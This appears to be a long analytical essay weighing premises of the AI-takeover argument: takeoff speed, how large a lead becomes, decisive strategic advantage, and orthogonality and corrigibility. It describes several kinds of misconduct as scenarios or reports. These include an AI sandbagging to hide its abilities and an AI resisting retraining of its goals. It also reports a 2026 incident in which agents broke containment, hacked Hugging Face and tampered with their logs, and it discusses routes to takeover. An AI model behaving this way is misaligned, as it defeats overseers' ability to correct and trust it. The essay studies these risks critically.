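Yudkowsky replied that an invention with 95% of the necessary ideas need not have even 10% of the effect. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency handled a tenth as many transactions, and chimpanzees, with brains much like ours, have not got a tenth of the way to the Moon. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates his view with an AI whose IQ triples every year. Somebody publishes a minor paper in the year it goes from 5 to 15, but the same rate of improvement changes everything in society in the year it goes from 66 to 200.

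Christiano had the most trouble with the example of chimpanzees. He answered that natural selection had not been selecting them for science or technology, so simple changes might have made them much better at both. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares this to a company that designs brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department, and whose sales leap when it finally does. AI companies, by contrast, are always looking for changes that would make their products more useful, so they should miss fewer large gains of this kind.

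Yudkowsky replied that natural selection had not selected for the ability to build nuclear power stations either. It favoured brains that were good at chipping handaxes and outwitting other people, and those brains turned out to be general enough for nuclear physics. That suggests small changes in design can sometimes produce a very wide range of abilities, and developers might come across such a change without knowing its full effects. The comparison shows that such a jump is possible, but it is much weaker evidence of how likely one is when thousands of people are searching for it.

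Progress in the game of go is easier to measure. Christiano estimated that go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. DeepMind's programs then rose about 3,200 points above the best system of 2012 in about five years, a gain that would have taken 16 years at the old rate. After allowing for extra hardware and faults in the ratings, Christiano conceded that they were probably ten years ahead of the trend. He attributed the jump to the fact that very few people had been investing in go before. If he is right, a comparable jump is less likely in mainstream AI research, where investment is enormous, but one could still come from a neglected area of the field.

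Yudkowsky also rejected the test. He expected world output to keep growing normally, by perhaps 5% a year, until everyone suddenly died. One reason was that regulation would delay AI's effect on the economy. An AI might be able to drive a car long before the law lets it, and designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day helps little if approval takes months. His other reason was that an AI might hide its abilities. Suppose an AI has an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months, and it needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity. Its best plan would be to pretend to be less capable for a year, and economic growth would look normal in the meantime.

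This makes his view hard to check, because an ordinary-looking economy is consistent with it whether or not a catastrophe is coming. Christiano's view predicts heavy investment and useful products well before superintelligence, and both have arrived. This is only modest evidence for Christiano's view, since investors can invest heavily in a technology without foreseeing what it will do next.

The test also does not measure locality, because world output could double in four years, as Christiano predicted, while one company pulled steadily away from the others.

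### What a six-month lead is worth

Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, has argued that a slow takeoff can still produce a decisive lead, because a fixed delay becomes a wider gap in technology as research speeds up. The growth equations show by how much. Suppose a rival follows exactly the same curve as the leader, six months later. If software efficiency triples every year, the leader's software is always 1.7 times as efficient as the rival's, since 3<sup>0.5</sup> is about 1.7. In case A, the accelerating example worked out earlier, efficiency after t years is (1 − 0.22t)<sup>−5</sup>. The leader is then 1.9 times ahead after one year:

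(0.89 / 0.78)<sup>5</sup> ≈ 1.9

By the time the leader's pace has risen tenfold, after about 4.1 years, the expression in brackets has fallen to 0.10 for the leader and 0.21 for the rival:

(0.21 / 0.10)<sup>5</sup> ≈ 41

The rival is still six months behind, but that gap now equals almost three and a half years of progress at the original pace. In case B, where progress fades, the same delay amounts to less and less progress, and after four years the leader is only about 1.5 times ahead.

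Rivals could make up for poorer software with more chips. If four rivals, each six months behind the leader and each with as many chips as the leader, pooled everything they have, they could run 2.3 times as many AI researchers as the leader under steady tripling, but only about a tenth as many at the tenfold pace in case A.

All this assumes that the rival finds every improvement itself, learning nothing from published papers, staff who change jobs or the leader's products, and stealing nothing. It also assumes that the leader does not use its position to buy up chips or sabotage anyone. If copying had cut the rival's delay to one month by the time the pace was tenfold, the leader would be 2.3 times ahead instead of 41. To hold the gap at its original 1.7, the rival would have to cut the delay to about 19 days.

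The main reply to Kokotajlo is therefore that delays might shrink as research speeds up. If AI makes discovery ten times as fast, it may also help competitors work out each other's methods faster. But nineteen days is short when a training run can take three months or more. A rival that learned of a new method would still have to train a model with it, unless it stole the finished model. Long training runs would also slow the leader, which case A leaves out. And as its lead became more valuable, the leader would have more reason to publish less and guard its systems better, so the delay could grow instead.

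So far no developer has got far ahead. From February 2024 to June 2026 the lead in capability changed hands 17 times, or about once every seven weeks. Open models, whose parameters anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months. The third premise requires that a leading company be able to use its lead to gain a larger one, and evidently none has been able to do so.

Both figures are less reassuring than they look, because they describe models that outsiders can test. A company can use a stronger model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it at all, and the unreleased model matters most for research. A company could therefore appear level with its rivals while its internal work was well ahead, though the rivals may be holding models back as well. The figures also come from a period in which people still directed the research, so today's close competition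 is good evidence about the present but rather weak evidence about a period of full automation. A four-month lead puts a company 1.4 times ahead under steady tripling, but about 16 times ahead at the tenfold pace in case A.

### A sudden takeoff from a new kind of AI

*How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that few people still find an overnight takeoff plausible, because experiments and training runs take time. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, is one of the few who still take a similar scenario seriously. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that a small group with little computing power could go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in zero to two years.

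He expects this to come from a learning method that nobody has yet discovered, not from large language models, which he thinks will never reach superintelligence. His evidence that such a method exists is the human cortex, the outer part of the brain, which he describes as a largely uniform learning system of about 100 million repeating units. Nobody knows how it works, but people have taken up farming, science and rocketry with essentially the same brain design as their ancestors on the savannah, who needed none of these.

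Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could run such a system at human level and speed, and could even train it from scratch. He estimates that getting from the first impressive version to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research, whereas *AI 2027* envisages millions. He expects it to take so little because of how the two kinds of AI learn. Language models get much of their ability by imitating human text, so they quickly reach what people already know, but it is unclear how they would go much further. A brain-like system would have to develop its abilities by itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games from the rules alone. Byrnes thinks that any system able to get that far could keep improving with little extra work.

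If he is right, ordinary human effort would be enough for a takeoff, because recalcitrance, in Bostrom's terms, would be low. The takeoff would not depend on the self-improvement loop, so estimates of r from language models would be irrelevant, as would most of the obstacles that could slow the loop, such as chip shortages and long training runs.

Christiano objects that with so much money at stake, somebody should have found the method already. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with extreme profit potential. But some simple ideas take a long time to find. Nobody put wheels on suitcases until long after it was possible, and the Riemann Hypothesis remains unproved despite a million-dollar prize.

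A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* accepts that a new method might appear but expects it to arrive in stages. Its discoverers would have a weak version first and would probably combine it with language models. Large companies would run it on huge clusters of chips while it was still inefficient. The commenter expects that somebody would use a far bigger machine to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card. The central ideas behind language models would fit into a 30-page guide, but developing them still took many years. The commenter estimates that even in go, a program like AlphaZero needed roughly 30 to 300 times as much computing to get from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one.

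Byrnes had anticipated part of this. He argues that for a takeoff to be gradual, something must hold the new method back after it has become impressive, and throughout hundreds of person-years of further work, but he could not see what that would be. The answer suggested in the reply is inefficiency. Early versions might need a thousand times as much computing as a human brain, and reducing that would take time. This seems more likely than a method that works almost perfectly as soon as anyone understands it. The cortex shows that an efficient learning method is possible, but evolution took a very long time to arrive at it, through many less capable brains.

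Byrnes's low estimate of computing needs also makes a single winner seem less likely. He says tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford to train such a system once the method was known. He still expects one AI to get far ahead, because AI would go from useless to overwhelming so quickly. The first AI to steal chips could use them to go after more, and its makers might not have told anyone how it worked. His case for a single winner therefore depends on extreme speed or on secrecy, whereas Kokotajlo's depends only on a delay that does not shrink.

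Byrnes expects the new method in perhaps 5 to 25 years, though he adds that nobody knows. He also expected language models to remain research aids, like search engines, rather than become researchers. That prediction looks less likely to hold than it did in 2025, now that Claude leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development under human supervision. If language models take over most research, they may find the new method themselves, and the companies that run the most of them would have the best chance of getting it first. If a small group found it instead, rankings of the leading models would give no warning, because Byrnes expects the new system to look unimpressive until shortly before it surpasses everything else.

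## Whether a lead in capability would give control of the world

The fourth premise is that a system with a large enough lead in capability could take over the world. To do so, it would have to overcome the dependence that leading AI companies still have on power stations, chip factories and staff that they do not fully control. People on both sides of the dispute use "control" to mean very different degrees of power.

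### What a decisive strategic advantage is

Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, quotes Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage as a level of "technological and other advantages" sufficient to achieve "complete world domination". An agent can meet this definition without ever using its advantages. Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, would also count willingness to use them, because a weapon that a government would never use gives it little power. Pimpale proposes a more practical test, under which an actor has the advantage if it could, and plausibly would, stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own while it continued to develop. A state that could permanently halt every rival AI project would pass, even if it governed nobody abroad, because it would eventually outgrow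 all opposition.

The advantage also depends on the opponents. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology good enough to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today. For the same reason, no fixed level of capability guarantees dominance. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, which discusses rivalry between the United States and China, argues that reaching superintelligence a week early would not bring supremacy, because supremacy depends on the gap in capabilities.

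Being the smartest system in the world is easy to confuse with having a decisive strategic advantage, but it is a weaker condition. Some model is always the smartest, and the lead has changed repeatedly since 2024 without giving any developer control of the world.

Sotala calls the ability to cause a catastrophe a major strategic advantage and sets the threshold at roughly ten million deaths. This need not take superhuman intelligence, since anyone with authority over a large nuclear arsenal could start a world war. But such a person could not then rule the world. According to the EA Forum entry, domination may be much harder than destruction because a ruler may have to be safe from every existing and future attack. A system that killed everyone and destroyed itself in the process would never have had a decisive strategic advantage.

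The last is being impossible to shut down. A program with copies on thousands of computers in dozens of countries might survive all attempts to delete it and still control only those computers.

Sotala argues that an AI could gain a decisive advantage with only the "crucial capabilities" for a takeover, even if it were mediocre at everything else. How good it would have to be depends on the world's defences, so nobody can determine the threshold by testing the AI alone.

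The plan to build first and fix later can fail even if no AI takes over the world. Sotala imagines two AI systems that could each gain a decisive advantage if they prepared for long enough. Each risks being overtaken by the other, so either might act early, despite poor odds, and kill hundreds of millions of people in a failed attempt. That danger would be reason enough to settle an AI's goals before building it, but it would not make premise 4 true, because the system would still have lost.

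### The American nuclear monopoly

Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* dates the American monopoly on nuclear weapons from the first test, on 16 July 1945, to the first Soviet test, on 29 August 1949. Writers on AI often treat those four years as the nearest thing to a decisive strategic advantage in modern history. In the comments on Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of a reading group on Bostrom's book, one reader suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities with its first few weapons and quickly building more. Another pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory and army and most of its factories in 1941 and 1942, and thought that losing a few more cities would just have given Stalin a reason to overrun the rest of Europe.

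The military records mostly support the second reader. In 1946 the United States had cores for fewer than a dozen bombs, according to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002). *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026) describes other limits. War planners counted on at least 100 bombs, but the United States had barely 50 in June 1948. In 1947 only 22 bombers could carry them, and they could reach some targets only on one-way missions. The United States had no spies inside the Soviet Union before 1949, so target folders were out of date and often wrong. A civilian commission guarded the bombs so closely that the officers planning the campaign knew little about them until the end of 1947.

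In May 1949 a committee of American officers examined what would happen if every bomb in the war plan of the time reached its target. Harmon, Rice and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, estimated that the attack on 70 cities could kill as many as 2.7 million people and would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. They did not expect it to bring about surrender. They thought it would make most Soviet citizens more willing to fight, and that the Soviet army could still advance rapidly into parts of Western Europe and the Middle East before fuel shortages slowed it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff broadly agreed, though they warned that nobody could firmly predict the psychological effects.

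Even the planned opening attack would have fallen short of the ten million deaths that Sotala sets as the threshold for a major strategic advantage, though the war that followed might easily have killed that many. The American stockpile then grew to 292 bombs by June 1950, nearly six times as many as two years before. But the Soviet Union had its own bomb by then, so the United States had taken about as long to make its lead usable as the Soviet Union took to catch up.

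Political will was missing too. Pimpale notes that several senior officers favoured a preventive war while the Soviet Union could not retaliate, but the idea never went beyond a strategy exercise.

The comparison with AI is imperfect. A bomb cannot design bombers, find targets or reorganise an air force, whereas a superintelligent system might work on all such tasks at once. But the United States already had a huge economy, a navy and foreign bases, none of which a new AI would own. Grace added in the discussion that even if the United States could have dominated the world, any small group involved in making the bomb would have found that hard. The physicists who understood the weapon had no army, and they did not decide how their government used it.

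The Spanish conquests in the Americas are the favourite counterexample. Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro each defeated an empire of millions with a few hundred men. Critics in the same discussion replied that disease was responsible for much of the Spaniards' success, and that large numbers of local rebels had joined them. Kokotajlo thought that the allies made the example more relevant, because an AI takeover might look like a war between human factions, with the AI advising one side, rather than a war between people and robots. On this reading, the conquests show how a small force can exploit divisions among its opponents, but they are weaker evidence for what superior technology can do by itself.

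### From intelligence to power

To take control of the world, an AI would have to turn its intelligence into influence over people and physical things. It differs most from a human genius in its ability to run as many copies of itself as it has chips for, all starting with the same skills. A person can attend only one meeting at a time and takes decades to train a successor.

Copies of the AI can earn money, such as by writing software, and use it to buy more chips and pay people to do physical work. The copies can also persuade people to cooperate, break into computers, and invent technology that makes these other resources matter less.

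The economic route alone would require an enormous lead. By one estimate in the reading group's discussion, a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. It would then produce the equivalent of $10 trillion a year, which Christiano observed would still be a modest share of world output. At 1,000 times, it would produce $1 trillion, less than the world's military budgets. In the accelerating example, a six-month lead made the leader's software only 41 times as efficient as its rival's, and software efficiency is not the same as economic output.

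A reader objected that the AI would not need half the world economy. It might need only enough to overcome the armed forces that mattered, or it could steal wealth faster than others created it. Christiano thought this overestimated what theft could achieve, because war takes large investments in people and equipment, and a firm that grew dominant by honest production would be more likely to have its property confiscated than to conquer anyone. He did allow that if AI research suddenly went from a minor activity to the source of nearly all power, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might come to hold 90%. But he thought others would probably see such a change coming.

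In 2001 Yudkowsky avoided most of this accounting by assuming that the AI would develop nanotechnology rapidly and independently. A machine that could assemble almost anything from atoms, including more machines like itself, would free the AI from relying on human factories, suppliers and employees, and from having to win a long economic competition. The "nearly absolute physical power" Yudkowsky described depends on this assumption more than on any other. Without nanotechnology, or a technology with a similar effect, the AI would have to get its power through institutions that people run.

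Chan and colleagues still list atom-by-atom manufacturing among the technologies that an intelligence explosion might produce sooner. Nobody has built it, and no existing AI system provides evidence about how long that would take. The claim that a superintelligence could do it in days or weeks is an inference from how much more powerful human thought is than that of other animals. The claim may be right, but a very large part of the argument depends on it.

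### Experiments and factories

The most practical objection is that even a very intelligent system would still need to build and test things. Chan and colleagues write that scientific experiments, supply chains for specialised materials, and regulation might prevent even generally superhuman systems from speeding up technology very much. By the logic of Amdahl's law, if construction and tests take up half of a ten-year project, the project will still take at least five years, however quickly an AI finishes the design.

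Defenders answer that a better thinker needs fewer tests. If careful analysis made half the experiments unnecessary, and the AI ran the rest two at a time, the five years would shrink to fifteen months. Some tests would be hard to speed up, such as those that depend on how a material ages. But an AI that needed months or a few years might still defeat an unprepared government, so the objection weakens the case for a takeover in days far more than the case for any takeover at all.

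François Chollet, an AI researcher, raised a more fundamental objection in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), arguing that intelligence is always tied to a situation and that most human ability lies outside the brain, in the tools, books and institutions of a civilisation. A person with an extraordinary brain who grew up alone in a jungle would accomplish little. In his view, people with exceptional IQs have not taken over the world because their surroundings limit what they can do.

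An old thought experiment from online debates makes the same point. If 100 of today's best scientists and military strategists were sent back to ancient Rome, each with a machine gun, the Romans would adapt, the visitors would run out of ammunition, and most of their knowledge would be useless without modern industry. Those who found this unconvincing proposed sending diplomats, doctors, engineers and religious leaders instead. This group could win over Rome's allies, bribe its officials and train local people, and might control the empire within ten years without fighting it. The sceptics answered that this version still assumed an implausibly powerful advantage, in social skill rather than technology.

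A modern AI would have an advantage over the travellers, because the world already has the computers, laboratories and factories it needs. It would be as if the travellers had found Rome making ammunition. The AI would also begin with much of civilisation's written knowledge, and a million copies dividing up the work could include many of the specialists that Chollet's lone genius lacks. This answers his comparison with high-IQ individuals fairly well, but not his point about surroundings, because the factories would still belong to somebody else and much of the skill needed to run them is not written down.

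### Power that depends on people

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, developed this line of criticism in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish an AI's capability from its power, by which they mean its ability to change its surroundings. They expect organisations to adopt AI over decades, as they adopted electricity, because firms have to reorganise their work and because people are cautious where mistakes can kill. An AI's power then depends on what people let it do, and people can limit its permissions, monitor it and keep the ability to override it.

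Rulers face a similar limit, because even the worst governments need soldiers who obey and officials who turn up for work. In a 2016 reply to Yudkowsky on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan agreed that AI systems would not automatically be nice but found dangerous AI no scarier than the dangerous governments that already exist. However, Chan and colleagues point out that automating important functions of the state could reduce the amount of human cooperation needed to seize power. Dictators lose power when the army stops obeying them, and that check disappears if machines do the army's work.

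The reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that society might hand over control before any AI attempts a takeover. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) describes how competition could lead people to do this gradually. As AI systems make up more of the economy, the incentive to give them further control grows. In Sotala's later account, an AI could officially only give advice and still run a company, if its advice had never been wrong and no manager wanted to risk their job by ignoring it.

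This version requires no new physics. If AI already runs power grids, factories and payment systems, a sudden rise in its abilities could turn a position that looked safe into control. Handing over these systems would probably take years, which gives people time to object. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that delegation alone is not permanent disempowerment, since people may keep the right to decide, replacements for the AI, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Premise 4 is therefore much more plausible in a heavily automated world than in one where people still operate the machinery, and society can influence how automated the world is when a takeoff begins.

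### Prediction and defence

A system that plans to take over the world has to foresee how billions of people will react. In many complex systems small errors grow exponentially, so better information extends a forecast only a little. If errors double every two days, making the starting measurements a thousand times more accurate extends the forecast by only about 20 days, because a thousandfold improvement offsets about ten doublings. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections.

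But long forecasts matter less to someone who can keep revising a plan. A chess player can win by responding better than the opponent on each move, without predicting the whole game. An AI that could study events continuously and change course within minutes might do well even with poor long-range forecasts. An elaborate secret plan lasting for years is unlikely to succeed exactly as designed, because prediction is limited, but people could still lose to an opponent that reacts faster than they do.

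Defenders would have AI as well. Chan and colleagues think attack and defence might keep pace in computing, where both can move at the speed of software. If programmers prove that a program has a certain security property, and the proof's assumptions hold, no attacker can break that property, however intelligent. But most software in use has no such proof, and people can still make mistakes with secure software. Defence is slower in biology, because somebody has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person.

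If the third premise is true, the defenders have the weaker AI. But they begin with nearly all the world's chips, money, factories and soldiers. Several also have nuclear weapons, which was not the case in 1945. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* says that a monopoly on power would probably require undermining mutual assured destruction, the threat that any nuclear attacker will be destroyed in return, and calls this "a high bar".

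For that threat to work, Pimpale writes, leaders must be willing to retaliate, enough of their weapons must survive a first strike, and the retaliation must do harm that matters to the attacker. An AI with no citizens to protect might not care about the losses that deter a government, although it would still need data centres and electricity. Rival states might also act first. According to Pimpale, *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that governments would sabotage a project before it gave anyone a decisive advantage. Pimpale notes that AI development is currently quite vulnerable to such attacks. Sabotage could prevent one system from dominating, but it could also start a war.

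### What AI systems did in 2025 and 2026

The clearest case of AI systems acting together against their instructions happened in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the cyber abilities of about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another. Chan and colleagues report that the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, obtained internet access without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get private information. The agents also tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

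METR investigated the incident and published its account in August. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents took part in the attack. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

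This is evidence for several steps of the route to power. The agents cooperated on a scale nobody had authorised, got out of the environment that was meant to contain them and broke into a real company. Their developer took a week to recognise what they had done. But the agents did not show that they could resist a determined attempt to shut them down. They ran on OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI moved to contain them once it knew. METR also found no attempt to gain lasting power. Even if the agents had made one, the stolen information would not have brought them any closer to running a factory or a government.

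The UK government's AI Security Institute tests similar skills on a simulated company network, where an AI has to complete a long chain of steps by itself. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the whole chain, though only in some attempts. This shows that an AI can carry out a long operation without a person correcting it. But the simulated network has no staff to notice the intruder and fight back, so the result is weaker evidence of what an AI could do against a well-defended target.

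AI has become more persuasive than critics expected. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The study weakens that prediction but doesn't quite refute it, because many people are glad to have given to charity, so donating may not be against their interests. Persuading an officer to join a coup would be harder, since the officer risks prison and has colleagues who argue against it.

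The biology evidence points the other way. In a randomised trial, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks, some with help from AI and others with only the internet. AI had no significant effect on how many completed the series. Very few in either group did, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit. Its models dated from mid-2025, and it tested beginners, whereas a powerful AI could hire experts. Still, the result supports the critics' claim that good information does not by itself produce practical skill.

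Sienicki and Sienicki warn that evidence for one step of a catastrophe does not automatically support the rest. Taking control of the world would require many steps. A system would have to keep its computers running while people tried to turn them off, secure supplies of power and chips, neutralise several nuclear-armed states, and sustain all of this long enough that nobody could reverse the result. In 2026 the evidence covered parts of the early steps and none of the later ones.

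Any single plan is unlikely to work because it has many steps. As an invented example, suppose a plan has six steps, and each has a 70% chance of success if the earlier ones have succeeded. The plan would succeed about 12% of the time. Sotala lists so many scenarios because an AI might have several routes available. With four independent plans like this one, the chance that at least one works is about 39%. Real plans would not be independent, because a failed attempt could alert the defenders to the next one. Plans could also share a flaw. If no AI can manage without human factories, every plan that assumes otherwise fails.

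## Whether Friendliness has to come first

The fifth premise is that a system that gained control of the world would use its power against human interests unless its makers had already made it Friendly, and that nobody would correct it in time. The argument depends on this premise because a system could control the world without doing anything bad. Two theses named by Bostrom, the orthogonality thesis and the instrumental convergence thesis, support the claim about how the system would act.

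### Any goal, and the usefulness of power

The orthogonality thesis holds that an AI with any level of ability can have almost any goal. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) gives the usual example of an extremely capable AI with a bad goal. A factory owner tells the AI to make as many paper clips as possible, takes a nap, and wakes to find it mining the whole planet for metal.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was trying to build a general AI, had doubts about this. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), he said that turning every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse was somehow a stupid goal, and he wanted an account of intelligence that explained why. Muehlhauser answered that it was stupid only by Goertzel's own goals, and that a system with this goal would be acting intelligently if it pursued it well.

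Another objection is that intelligent systems would cooperate with people because they would benefit. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of Goertzel's *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010) argued that an AI that wiped out humanity would give up an endless series of profitable exchanges. Economists have shown that even someone who is better at everything can gain from trade. But other commenters pointed out that this argument assumes the stronger party can't turn its trading partner into something more useful. For example, an AI might gain 10 units a day by trading with a city rather than ignoring it, but 1,000 by using the city's land and materials for its own machines.

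The best objection is that the thesis, even if true, shows that a mind with terrible goals is possible but gives little evidence that anyone is likely to build one. AI companies train their models on human writing and reward them for being helpful, rather than picking a mind at random from all possible minds.

Defenders therefore also have to claim that training often produces the wrong goal. Salib describes an AI that researchers trained to open locked chests, using up one key per chest. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers then gave the AI twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it could not use. It had learned to value something that was only correlated with its reward. Salib compares this to natural selection, which favoured people who left many descendants but produced people who care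 about food and sex. The experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often it happens in large models or how bad the resulting goals are.

The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation, acquiring resources and gaining power, help with nearly every final goal. For example, a machine built to make paper clips can't make them if someone unplugs it. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, report a similar list by the researcher Steve Omohundro, which also includes protecting one's present goals from change.

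But a system may never pursue an aim that would be useful to it. A chess program would win more games by disabling its opponent's computer, yet it searches only through moves on the board. A system with a small task and a short deadline would also gain little from taking over the world. Salib replies that even an AI that has to remove the dust from just one room might use up a large share of the world's resources by checking again and again for a missed speck. That seems a real danger for a system that weighs every possible action and never treats a job as finished, but less of a danger for one that stops when the result is good enough. The thesis is therefore strongest for systems with open-ended goals and a wide choice of actions. AI agents have been gaining a wider choice of actions, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

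### Why the order matters

A system with the wrong goal usually has a reason to resist when people try to change that goal. Suppose an AI values only paper clips, and expects to make a million if its makers leave it alone and none if they retrain it to make staples. It judges the retraining by its present goal, so it has a reason to prevent it. A weak AI has the same reason but can't act on it, so its makers can correct it whatever its goals are. Once the AI is stronger than its makers, they can correct it only if its goals lead it to accept correction.

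In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky proposed a design meant to have this property. The AI would treat its current goals as a guess about what Friendliness is, and what its programmers said as evidence about whether the guess was right, so a correction would help it towards its goal. He wrote that the design had to be in place by the time the AI could resist changes and could work out that changing its goals would defeat its current ones.

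In its 2001 form, the friendly-first claim is mostly about timing. Yudkowsky recommended that commercial projects add each structural safeguard one step before the AI's development made it necessary. He did not ask programmers to settle every moral question before writing any code. He thought they were nearly certain to make mistakes, and he wanted an AI that would help repair them. A mistake about what is good would be a small risk in such an AI, but a mistake in the part that makes it accept correction might be permanent.

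### Designing for the worst case

Yudkowsky explained his assumptions by comparing them to plans for a toll bridge. A cautious accountant assumes that half the expected number of drivers will come, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times as many, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. He thought caution in forecasting AI and caution in designing it could differ in the same way, and he compared the two in a table.

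| | Cautious forecast | Cautious design |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | Slow, and needs people's help or experience of the real world | Rapid and self-directed, with no human input during the changes |
| Ability needed to start it | Near human level | No general intelligence |
| Takeoff | Months or years | Weeks or hours |
| Balance of power | The AI has to cooperate with people to survive | The AI has its own nanotechnology, and bargaining may not restrain it |
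| Errors | Someone can always pull the plug on the first version | The first version must reach superhuman ability without one unrecoverable error |

The right-hand column lists what engineers should prepare for. It isn't in itself a prediction, just as designing a bridge to hold a traffic jam of trucks doesn't imply that one will happen. But in the same text Yudkowsky also called an ultrarapid takeoff the most likely outcome, and that claim needs its own evidence.

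Training runs that take months are evidence against a takeoff in hours, at least for the present kind of AI. They are not evidence against preparing for one, because a safeguard that works against a fast, independent system should also work against a slow one. Whether to prepare depends largely on how much work and delay it involves. Yudkowsky hoped that designing for the worst case would take fairly little extra effort, though he admitted that designers could always make assumptions so cautious that the problem became impossible. The case for the extra safety is strong if it takes a few months of work, but if it means giving up advanced AI for decades, people also have to count the benefits they would lose.

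### Controlled ascent

An AI's ability to take off and the quality of its goals might not develop together. Yudkowsky thought that a takeoff would become possible once a system had enough computing power and was good enough at rewriting its code, however little work anyone had done on Friendliness. His example was EURISKO, Lenat's self-modifying program. When Lenat switched it on, the only safeguard was that a takeoff happened to be impossible. By contrast, physicists had written a paper to check that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere.

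His remedy was a "controlled ascent", in which the AI stops improving itself until its programmers have caught up. In a simple system, a counter would record each improvement, and the programmers would regularly press a button to confirm that they had looked at the latest changes. If 50,000 unconfirmed improvements build up, the system stops trying to improve itself and signals for help. At 51,000 it saves its work and shuts down. If the system normally makes 1,000 improvements a day, the programmers could take a two-week holiday without triggering either step, because only 14,000 would build up. The system checks the count after every improvement, since many might happen within an hour.

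Yudkowsky called the counter makeshift. It counts improvements but doesn't measure their importance, so it could miss a few very large ones. The AI might also delete the counter, thinking it was a bug. A more advanced AI would need to agree with the limit. Its goals would have to include the idea that improving too much without outside guidance could make it unFriendly, so that further improvement became undesirable once the guidance had fallen behind. Even then he would be "dreadfully, dreadfully nervous", and he doubted that a Friendly AI would accept a permanent delay.

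Developers in 2026 have some natural stopping points that he did not count on. A company has to decide to start each large training run and can examine the previous model first. But a pause helps only if people use it to find out what is wrong.

### A takeover by a Friendly AI

Yudkowsky thought a Friendly AI could still become enormously powerful. He wanted the first superintelligence to act as a "Transition Guide" that would develop nanotechnology safely and help humanity through the change. In one scenario, it would become something like an operating system for all the matter that people use, and would make it physically impossible to kill or injure anyone without that person's permission. He argued that people tend to abuse power because they evolved to do so, and that an AI need not have this tendency.

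On this account, premise 4 can be true while premise 5 is false, because an AI could gain control of the world and harm nobody. Hanson still objected. In the comments on *What I Think, If Not Why*, he told Yudkowsky that many people would see an attempt to build such an AI as "an act of war against them", however well its makers meant. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would not impose its programmers' opinions but would work from what humanity as a whole would want after reflection, much as a person might offer to divide a pie into equal shares. This reply addresses fairness, but Hanson was also concerned about consent. People who had never agreed to the project could fear it and try to stop it even if its makers had succeeded.

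### Goertzel's case for learning from early systems

Goertzel had worked with Yudkowsky's organisation, then called the Singularity Institute, and had nominally been its Director of Research. In 2010, after its supporters told him that his AI project might kill everyone, he wrote a reply to what he called the "Scary Idea", the claim that building advanced AI without a provably safe design would very probably end the human race. He could not find a clear argument for this claim, so he wrote one himself. The full essay, on the website of IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of new technology, divides the argument into four parts.

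1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values might soon lose its respect for them.
3. Once AI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless it starts from a provably Friendly design, such a takeoff would very probably produce an AI that does not respect people's right to exist.

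Goertzel found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible, but he rejected most of the rest. Human values have changed a great deal over history, and they seemed robust to him. He thought a hard takeoff was possible but very unlikely before an AI had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent person, and he expected progress towards that level to be gradual. He had no strong view of what would happen after a takeoff by an AI that seemed friendly but had not been proven so. He wrote that showing something frightening is possible is very different from showing that it is likely.

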